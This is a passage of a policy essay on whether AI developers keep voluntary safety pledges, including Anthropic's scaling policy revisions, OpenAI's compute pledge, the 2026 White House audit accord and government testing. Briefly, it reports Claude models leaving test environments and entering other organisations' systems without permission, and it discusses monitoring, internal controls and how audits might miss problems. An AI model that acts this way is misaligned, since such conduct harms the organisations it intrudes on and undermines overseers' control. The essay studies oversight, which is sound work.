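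Stricter indicators could account for some of these losses. Comparing the two years using only the indicators that stayed the same would show how much. Until someone does that, the fall from 58 to 40 is weak evidence that developers in general became more secretive, although some probably did.

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argues in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* that differences in transparency between companies depend mostly on how much each chooses to prioritise it, not on incentives across the industry. If that is right, the public promises of 2023 and 2024 did not create a strong shared incentive to disclose. But the index covers many things that companies never promised to reveal, including details of their training data, so it only indirectly measures whether they kept their promises.

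### The accord on elections

Companies' reporting on a pledge about AI in elections was similarly patchy. In February 2024, 27 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord in Munich to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They made eight commitments, such as assessing their models for election risks, detecting deceptive content and educating the public.

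The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what the companies had reported a year after the accord. They had three chances to report. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, they were invited to publish updates on the accord's website in September, and the Brennan Center sent its own request in December. About 85 percent gave Warner some information, but fewer than half sent an update to the website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. Across all three, companies addressed an average of about two-thirds of the eight commitments.

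The Brennan Center rated each commitment as met, partly met, not met or not applicable. For example, it marked content rules as not applicable to the chip designer ARM. This is fairer than the automatic passes that Wang and colleagues gave for watermarking, because it neither rewards nor penalises a company for something it does not do.

Google's ratings show how much the results depended on wording. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated Google's commitment to public education as partly met based on a website update, which said that Google supported media literacy efforts but gave no details. The same commitment got the full rating based on Google's reply to Warner, which described election information panels and a €25 million investment in media literacy. The researchers accepted company claims without checking them.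 The final table used each company's best rating from the three reports, which reduces the effect of wording for companies that replied more than once.

Companies received 65.5 percent of the "not met" ratings because they sent no report. Treating a missing report as a broken promise is more reasonable here than in most studies of voluntary commitments, where it would be unfair. The signatories of the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* had promised transparency to the public, so a company that reported nothing had broken at least that commitment, whatever it was doing about deceptive content.

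The Brennan Center acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of any major election in 2024. This does not show that the accord worked, because the danger may have been smaller than people feared, and many platforms had their own reasons to remove fake videos of candidates.

### Additional effect

The average White House signatory scored 53 percent, but it might have scored 20 or 50 percent without signing, so the score alone doesn't measure the pledge's effect. A better study would score signatories and similar companies that did not sign, both before and after the pledge. If the signatories rose from 30 to 55 percent while the others rose from 20 to 40, a reasonable first estimate of the pledge's effect would be 5 percentage points, the signatories' 25-point rise minus the others' 20-point rise.

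Wang and colleagues had no comparison group and no scores from before the pledge. Their automated search covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed, so some of the actions that earned points may predate the pledge. Cohere, for example, received credit for external red-teaming because it took part in a public challenge in August 2023, a month before it signed.

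All sixteen companies passed the indicator for reporting what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers. The indicator for external testing is more informative, because such testing was the main new promise of the first seven signatories. After 17 months, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published enough to show that they had kept this promise, but Amazon, Inflection and Microsoft had not.

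OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. This was a change in conduct, since the institute did not exist when they signed the pledge in July 2023. It is hard to tell how much of the change came from the pledge and how much from the government creating an institute to share models with. The other fourteen signatories had no comparable arrangement on record.

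The Seoul deadline provides the best evidence that a promise changed what companies did. METR covered three frameworks in its August 2024 study, listed twelve by early 2025, and found no more by the end of 2025. If the promise prompted companies to publish, one would expect this cluster around the deadline. Some of them might have published anyway because their rivals did, so the nine additional frameworks are closer to an upper limit on the promise's effect than an estimate of it. Six signatories published no framework, so the promise had no visible effect on publication in their case.

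The effect on how companies build and release models was probably smaller. In METR's comparison, Cohere's framework has neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting work. Naver's framework gives conditions for halting deployment and Nvidia's gives conditions for halting development, but neither defines thresholds, so both companies have more room to decide whether a test result is bad enough to stop.

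## Do promises hold when keeping them becomes costly?

Firm conditions for halting work are useful only if the company keeps them until they apply. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case for checking this, because Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023 and keeps a log of the changes. In 2025 Anthropic put one demanding set of safeguards in place, roughly as promised, but in February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause, which it had not yet had to act on.

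### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy borrowed its structure from the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required stronger safeguards than the one below. Models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) showed early signs of dangerous abilities. A model at ASL-3 would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic (2023) wrote "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind those required. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints".

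Anthropic also addressed competition in a footnote, which ruled out using rivals' dangerous models as an excuse to loosen its own rules, to avoid a "race to the bottom". The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

Anthropic's commitment to pause sounded firmer in one document than in another. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement on the British government's proposals, called the commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic's launch announcement said more mildly that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in some circumstances, and described the commitments as the company's "current best guess".

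The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) came thirteen months after the first. It kept the promise to pause training, but a new footnote allowed roughly the excuse that the first version had ruled out. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards on the grounds that its models would add little to the existing risk. It would then have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

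Other changes in 2024 look more like ordinary learning. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months so its teams would not have to rush. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, an omission that outsiders could not easily have discovered.

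In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define its ASL-4 tests by the time it had an ASL-3 model. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the change extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people misusing a model rather than from an employee stealing it. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first activated ASL-3 safeguards and had to meet it.

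The ASL-3 safeguards still took considerable work. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and describes the burden on the company as reasonable. In the 2024 version, Anthropic estimated that the security standard would require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees. If Anthropic's account is right, the promise changed its conduct while the burden was moderate.

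### The rewrite of February 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were approaching another threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. On February 10 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the general promise to pause.

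Anthropic had just published a similar report on Opus 4.6 without being obliged to, so it was probably not trying to avoid the written explanation. The requirements further ahead were a bigger problem. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found the strictest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". It also complained of an anti-regulatory political climate and ambiguous test results. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove whether the risk was high or low. By the time a slower laboratory trial was finished, more powerful models were available.

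Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise because it expected competitive pressure, not because a rival had already overtaken it during a pause.

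The company was also under other pressures. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) lists a dispute with the Pentagon and a filing for a share sale within the same six months. The timing alone does not show that either was connected to the rewrite.

Critics disagreed about how much had been lost. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic now had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models, since it had promised to make a good argument for safety and would itself decide whether the argument was good. According to a discussion under that piece, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, wrote that he had been right to call the policy empty, though a reader there asked where he had said so in advance.

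In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they also reacted badly to the policy at first. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have attracted much more attention than publishing a worrying report. They viewed the policy more favourably after reading it closely, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

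A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. If people heard this before joining or supporting Anthropic, the company benefited from a firmer promise than the one it later described.

### What stayed firm and what became a goal

The table compares the second version with the July 2026 version, which appears to be the latest.

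| | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay development only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Required, with an exception if rivals lack them | Keep at least ASL-3 protections; the strongest measures are recommendations for the whole industry |
| Plans for safety work | Non-binding descriptions | Dated public goals, "not hard commitments" |
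| Public reporting | Summaries of test results and safeguards when a model comes out | A full risk report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| Outside review | A yearly check of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | The same check, plus a public review of risk reports in limited cases |

Anthropic gave itself more freedom over its future conduct and promised more disclosure in return. Its risk reports must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If the explanation depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the policy. Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, and it delayed training in November 2026, nine months after it dropped the general promise.

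A risk report must have outside review if the Trust requests it, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and the trend seems likely to speed up further. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the overall pace must double. If AI doubled researchers' output but other causes slowed progress by the same amount, the model would not meet this threshold.

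This definition could soon matter a great deal. Anthropic's baseline is the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to the work. METR's estimate of a doubled pace on well-specified tasks sounds close to the threshold but uses a different baseline. Anthropic itself decides whether its models have crossed the threshold.

The revisions since February have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising to show the complete risk report to all staff with ordinary clearance, and promised to show it to at least 200 employees instead. It said some of the information was too sensitive to share more widely in a growing company.

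### Goals met, moved and retired

Anthropic publishes its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. On October 19, 2026, it announced that it had met one goal more than two months early. The goal was to build an automated system that could find ways around its safeguards better than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. The test paired each of eight questions about biological weapons with each of three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

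That is a strong result on a fairly narrow test. Anthropic chose the questions, ran the comparison and judged the outcome, and it has promised to publish the details.

In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of two other goals, both ambitious security projects, from May 15 to September 30 because it wanted the staff for more urgent security work. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" this phase, although it had put little effort into the physical security that one project would need.

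Anthropic had an October 1 deadline for a goal on keeping its models in line with Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how they should behave. It retired the goal on October 19, having done most of what it planned. But it had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than intended, and had stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the Constitution because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Stopping a redundant check is sensible, and a binding rule might have forced Anthropic to continue it. But the decision also shows how easily a company can drop a goal that it never described as a commitment.

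Anthropic has set itself a deadline of January 15, 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of AI development. The framework would give governments options for dealing with AI that speeds up AI research faster than safety work can keep up. Anthropic promised to publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one, so it can miss this goal only by publishing neither by the deadline. A proposal on embedded evaluators is due on December 15, 2026.

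### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI made its safeguards depend on what its competitors did. The first version of its safety framework, the December 2023 Preparedness Framework, allowed it to release only models whose risk it rated medium or lower after safeguards. In the 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

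OpenAI presented the new version as an update for more capable models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments. He noted that OpenAI had cut back a requirement to test fine-tuned models (versions given extra training for a particular purpose) and had left this out of its list of changes.

| Policy | What a rival does | What the company may or must do |
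|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Releases a dangerous model | Keep its own safeguards, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to | May lower its own safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements, but must announce it |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Is clearly not close to building a highly capable model | Must delay until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until its lead has gone |
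| Anthropic, 2026 | Makes a strong argument for safety, as do all others at the same level | Must match them, and delay if necessary |

Between April 2025 and February 2026, both companies had a clause that allowed them to lower their standards. If a third developer had released a dangerous model with no safeguards, both could have weakened their own without breaking their commitments. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would not have helped much, because a company can be more protective than a rival with no safeguards and still provide very little protection.

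Anthropic's 2026 clauses work in the opposite direction, since its standards start lower and rise if certain conditions are met. Williams and Freund welcome Anthropic's further promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard when doing so would burden Anthropic no more than it burdened the rival. This promise does not require any delay.

The two clauses that do require a delay may rarely apply. They apply only if Anthropic has a clear lead or has strong evidence that every competitor at the same level is careful. Neither condition holds in a close race with one careless company. Such a race is realistic, since Amodei describes the leading American developers as rarely more than a few months apart, and it is when the public would most want somebody to slow down. If every company adopted the matching clause, each could wait for the others to prove they were safe before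 improving its own safeguards.

OpenAI does not appear to have used its clause. It has been planning to revise the framework again since it paused training in August 2026.

### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Compute, the computing power needed to train and study models, is probably an AI company's scarcest resource.

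The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. A few days later Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and never given it anything close to 20 percent.

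The pledge was hard to check, even though it gave a number. OpenAI did not publish the starting amount of compute, and according to Fortune's sources it never settled how to calculate the share. Many people understood the promise as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, but it covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team was due 20 units over four years. If OpenAI's total later grew to 1,000 units, those 20 would be only 2 percent of it.

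The vague wording doesn't fully explain what happened. If the team received far less than 20 percent of even the 2023 amount of compute, OpenAI broke the promise even on the narrowest reading. Competition for compute inside the company seems a likely cause, since chips used for this research were unavailable for products. The four-year pledge ends in July 2027. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute it has devoted to the research, so the public still depends on what former employees and anonymous sources have told reporters.

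### A late model card and a missed deadline

Companies sometimes fail to keep promises even when they would be easy to keep. In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of its models for all significant new public releases. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and called the release experimental. The report, known as a model card, followed about three weeks later.

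Google said that it publishes a model card when a model becomes generally available, and that an experimental release is a way to gather feedback first. Critics, including 60 British parliamentarians who signed an open letter that August, objected that the public was already using the model. The White House text sets no deadline and does not mention experimental releases, so Google could argue that it had kept its word. But a report on dangers is most useful before people start using a model, and Google had to test the model before release anyway. Writing up the results sooner would have taken some staff time, or at worst caused a short delay.

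xAI's promise was clearer. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025, just in time for the summit deadline set in Seoul, and said that it would release a revised version within three months. The draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing. The three months ended in May without a new version or a public explanation, as The Midas Project pointed out. xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, in July and published the finished framework in late August.

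The cost of safety does not easily explain this delay, because several smaller companies had written a framework on time. xAI may have cared little about the promise, or expected no consequences for missing the date. It now has a framework, but the Future of Life Institute found that it does not tie a breached threshold to a decision about release.

### Learning, competition or vagueness

When companies weaken a promise, they usually cite experience, while critics tend to blame competition. The promise may also never have meant anything definite. All three explanations can be true of the same change, but they predict different things.

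If a company revises its commitments because it has learned from experience, it should be able to point to a test or safeguard that worked badly, and its revisions should make some rules stricter and others looser. Anthropic's longer testing interval and the new powers it gave the Trust fit this pattern well. The strongest evidence of learning would be internal documents showing that staff proposed a change before anyone knew whether the next model would cross a threshold.

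Competition should mostly weaken the rules that slow a company down or cost it money, particularly when a model is about to trigger them or a rival has just moved ahead. The narrower security standard of May 2025 and the rewrite of February 2026 both fit this pattern, and Anthropic gives competition as a reason. It already knew about competition in 2023, when it refused to treat rivals' behaviour as an excuse, but it could have learned since then that governments would not step in as early as it had hoped. It had expected that by the time its models needed the hardest safeguards, the world would see the danger and governments would help coordinate a response.

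The competition explanation can be tested if a law or an agreement makes every frontier developer slow down. A company that dropped its promise only because of rivals should then restore it. If it gives a new reason not to, competition was probably not the whole explanation.

Vagueness is easier to test in advance. Before a deadline arrives, somebody could give the commitment to ten independent readers and ask each what would count as a breach. If the readers disagree widely, the company has promised little. They would probably disagree about whether Google's card was late and how much compute OpenAI owed its team, but almost certainly agree about xAI's three-month deadline.

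Anthropic's promise to pause is a harder case. The basic duty was clear, but it depended on thresholds that the company later found "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This makes it hard to tell the effect of learning from that of competition, because a company under pressure has a motive to find the evidence unclear.

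### Revising a promise in public

Anthropic's defenders reply that changing a rule openly is better than keeping it on paper and breaking it. Williams and Freund compare three options the company had. It could have kept the promise and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for careless rivals, which would have tempted it to understate the extra risk from its own models. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option, provided Anthropic carries out its new reporting and other companies do not copy only the weaker commitments.

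The contrast with OpenAI's computing pledge supports them, because anyone can compare versions of Anthropic's safety policy, whereas outsiders learned that OpenAI had failed to keep its pledge only because people left and talked to reporters. But even a published change can be easy to miss. Anthropic's web page describes the March 2025 update as minor and mentions a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds, but leaves the dropped promise about ASL-4 tests to a more detailed log. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the change in May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and later added a clarification that a linked comparison of the two versions did discuss it.

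Openness also does little to restrain a company that can change a rule on the day it becomes inconvenient. In 2024 Anthropic promised to publish a new version of its policy before any changes took effect. It now promises to publish it by the day they take effect, so it no longer has to give notice. A promise to wait 90 days before loosening a rule would preserve most of the company's flexibility while giving employees, customers and legislators time to object.

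A law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks makes quiet breaches riskier, but also gives them a reason to promise less in the documents the law covers. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Mowshowitz reproduces criticism from Calvin, who calls the compliance document weaker and objects that it contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary flexibility.

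## Can a voluntary pledge be checked from outside?

Calvin could criticise Anthropic's compliance document because Anthropic had published it. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the company's staff follow it. Customers, recruits and journalists can punish a broken promise only if they find out about it, so a company that expects to keep a breach secret has little reason to worry about its reputation.

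Outsiders can detect some breaches of a pledge. If a model gets into another company's systems, for example, that company may notice and complain. A skipped safety test has no victim to report it, so outsiders usually learn of it only if an employee talks, and even then the news tends to come late. Duball notes that The New York Times reported on September 29, 2026, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. The newspaper had seen company emails, but its report came more than two months after the break-in.

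On the same day, six companies signed an accord meant to catch such problems earlier. The 2023 commitments had left open who would audit the companies. Under the new accord, an external auditor does this, but the company that hires the auditor decides much of the arrangement.

### One accord with two names

*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump posted the text on Truth Social as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball and Londono use the name Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, almost certainly for the same document. The plan Duball describes has the same six signatories, came out of the same meeting and makes the same four points. It also contains the phrase "robust internal controls", which *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard,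 2026) quotes from the text Trump posted.

"Super intelligence" here means AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to use the new term. The accord therefore covers today's frontier models, not just future systems smarter than any human.

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both had signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, so they presumably do not oppose pledges in general.

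Mark Zuckerberg, the head of one of the companies under audit, reportedly pitched the idea for the accord at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text, including the terms of the audit. According to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), he started thinking about it at that dinner, a week before the signing. That timing would help explain why the accord is only two pages long, including a page of signatures.

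### Four layers of control

Mascellino describes four layers:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. This includes risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. The company also makes sure that its models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal review team.** The team checks that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
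3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord covers training as well as release, which matters because the incidents of 2026 happened during testing inside the companies. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

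Several layers of checking can catch more problems than a single layer. Suppose the controls, the review team and the auditor each miss 30 percent of problems. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 2.7 percent. But the auditor and the review team probably rely on many of the same records. If the company never logs one problem in ten, all three will miss that tenth as well as 2.7 percent of the rest, or about 12 percent in total. An auditor who can look beyond the company's own logs therefore helps more than another person reading them.

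A review team might have caught OpenAI's failure to use its own monitoring tool in the July test, since one person assigned to check which monitoring was switched on could have found it in an afternoon. But the emails in The New York Times suggest that some staff raised concerns, so OpenAI also needed somebody with the authority to act on them. The board committee could fill that role if its members hear about warnings before a test and not just in a quarterly summary.

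Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies already take some of these measures or had previously promised to. Anthropic's policy, for instance, provides for a yearly outside check of whether the company followed its own procedures. Internal review may change more, since seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for internal audit.

### What the companies agreed to do

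In Mascellino's paraphrase, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should establish" the four layers. On its own, "should" could be read as advice. But the signatories also committed to the measures whether or not a legislature later makes them law, so a signatory that never hires an auditor would have broken its commitment.

A bad audit is harder to define. The accord sets no penalty and doesn't require anyone to publish an auditor's findings. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

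Wheeler's objection matters most for the standard the auditor applies. OpenAI, for example, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. An auditor could stage 300 fake break-ins and time the alerts. If every alert came in time, the auditor could be about 95 percent confident that the system is late less than once in a hundred break-ins. The same confidence that it is late less than once in ten thousand would take about 30,000 fake break-ins. Neither test would show whether 30 minutes, a target OpenAI chose itself, is soon enough.

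The accord provides for the companies to meet regularly and agree on standards. Common standards would make audits easier to compare and stop a company from passing merely because it had set itself an easy target. But the standards could end up only as strict as the least careful signatory is willing to accept.

### The dates agreed in December

The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, 2026, after a meeting with the government's AI task force, the White House published dates for all six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to hold" a meeting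 of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These dates are an improvement because they make a broken promise much easier to spot. But the auditors have no deadline for starting or finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline on the list without an auditor having examined any model. The technical controls have no common deadline either, because each company sets its own timeline in its roadmap.

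The order is also a little odd, because the companies will hire their auditors up to a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. This could help if the auditors contribute to the standards, but they would then be judging their own work. The board committees may also hold their January meetings before any auditor has reported, and would then be reviewing compliance based on what managers tell them.

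The companies have agreed to announce only the roadmap. Outsiders will know on January 1 whether each company has published one. They may not know whether a company has hired an auditor, whom it chose or what the contract covers, unless the company or the White House tells them. A company that names its auditor and publishes the contract terms would give far better evidence than one that reports only that it has complied.

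The task force could ask for these details. Trump said in September that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and the task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, seems to have taken on at least part of that role. The accord gives it no power to punish a company. The government has some informal influence because the companies want its support for data centres that many communities oppose, but it may not want to use that influence against the companies. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

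### Other pledges compared

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026 is vaguer about how compliance would be checked. According to Stanciuc, its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and agree to share alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The table compares it with the accord and the older Seoul commitments.

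| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises | 20 organisations, counting later additions | Six American companies | Ten companies, alongside six countries |
| Main action | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | Set up controls, a review team, an external auditor and a board committee | Outside testing "where appropriate", incident alerts and ways to shut systems down |
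| Deadline | February 2025 for the framework | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 | None |
| Who checks | The company decides, and explains "how, if at all" outsiders take part | An auditor that the company hires | Outside testers, where appropriate |
| What others get to see | The framework and reports on its use, with exceptions for sensitive information | The roadmap, but not necessarily the audit | Alerts about serious incidents |
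| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

The accord has the strongest provision for checking, but the Seoul text gives the public more to examine. METR could count the published frameworks and show that the total had stopped at twelve. Nobody will be able to count good audits this way if the audit reports stay private.

Companies can also choose which pledge to join. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, while Google and Meta signed only the accord. A customer comparing Microsoft with Google on outside testing therefore has two different promises to go on, neither of which comes with a published result.

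### An auditor that the company pays

An auditor hired by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an audit firm earns $10 million a year from an AI company and expects to keep the work for another five years. If a harsh report creates a 40 percent chance that the company will replace the firm, writing one costs the firm $20 million on average. If a lenient report carries a 5 percent chance that the problem comes out later, and the scandal would lose the firm $200 million of other business, the lenient report costs $10 million on average, so a firm that cared only about money would write that one.

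These figures are invented, but they help compare remedies. Publishing the reports would let other experts look for mistakes. If this raised the chance of exposure from 5 to 15 percent, the soft report would cost $30 million and the harsh one would become the better choice. A five-year contract that the company could not end early would remove most of the cost of a harsh report, at least until it came up for renewal.

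A company with a long contract could still choose a lenient auditor, so someone other than its managers has to make the choice. The accord's board committee could do it, but its members also have a duty to shareholders, who might not want an auditor to recommend delaying a launch. Anthropic has gone a little further for reviews of its risk reports, since its Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. The six companies could also pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the auditors. None of this requires a new law, but each company would have to agree to give up some control.

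The small number of clients makes the problem worse. A specialist in frontier AI may have six possible clients under the accord and could lose a sixth of its market if one leaves, whereas an accounting firm with thousands of customers can lose one with little effect.

Audit firm executives who make this argument usually sell such services, so stricter requirements would bring them more work. Their firms can also gain from independence rules that happen to exclude competitors. This is a good reason to be careful with their estimates of how much auditing a company needs. The conflict of interest is still real, though, because it comes from who pays the auditor and who can dismiss it.

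### Evaluators inside the company

A visiting auditor may see only what a company has prepared. The embedded evaluators Anthropic committed to in autumn 2026 would work inside the company all year, with access like an employee's. They could compare a test report with the conversations that led to it. They might also notice that a team had skipped a test or quietly started using a new model in its own research, which a visiting auditor could easily miss. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have heard the staff's warnings about security before the July break-in.

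Being close to the staff also has a drawback, because people who eat lunch with a team every day may come to see its deadlines as reasonable and its shortcuts as normal. If they hope for a job at the company later, they have another reason to be agreeable. Rotating them every year would reduce this risk, but new people would take time to learn where to look.

The value of the arrangement depends heavily on what the evaluators may say in public, and the publication rules in Anthropic's forthcoming proposal will matter at least as much as the access rules. Anthropic can fairly keep some things secret, such as details of its security or instructions for making a weapon. But if it can veto any sentence, the public will hear mostly good news. A reasonable compromise would let Anthropic remove specific dangerous details but leave the evaluators free to publish their conclusion and say how much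 the company removed.

Anthropic can also end the evaluators' access, because it made the commitment on its own. It could at least make this hard to do quietly. If the evaluators published a one-line monthly statement confirming that they still had full access, a missing statement would alert the public.

### Testing by governments

Government testers don't depend on an AI company for their income, and they may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that no private auditor could. The American and British AI safety institutes have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and in late 2024 they jointly published results for one model from each company. But the companies gave the institutes access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

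The Trump administration set up a broader voluntary system with the White House's June 2, 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which refers to "working collaboratively with the private sector". The administration asks companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The request was for 90 days in an earlier draft, and the bill that Cruz blocked in the Senate would have required at least 45.

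A month may be enough to run a standard set of tests. It leaves less time to investigate a strange result, and hardly any for the company to fix a serious problem and have the model retested. Access before release also does little to help outsiders check models that a company uses internally, perhaps for months, before selling them.

The public also could not see how the system worked. On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups urged Trump to publish the framework behind the order, objecting to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy makes sense for a test on nerve agents, but it is harder to justify for the rules on who tests what, and when. Without seeing those rules, outsiders can't tell whether the government applies the same tests to every company or is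 more lenient with those it favors.

A government also has interests in the result. It may want to use a powerful model itself or to stay ahead of China, and would then not welcome a finding that delays the model. Trump said on September 29 that the race with China would have no "second place". A government institute might soften its report because the president wants the model released, just as a private auditor might soften one to keep a client.

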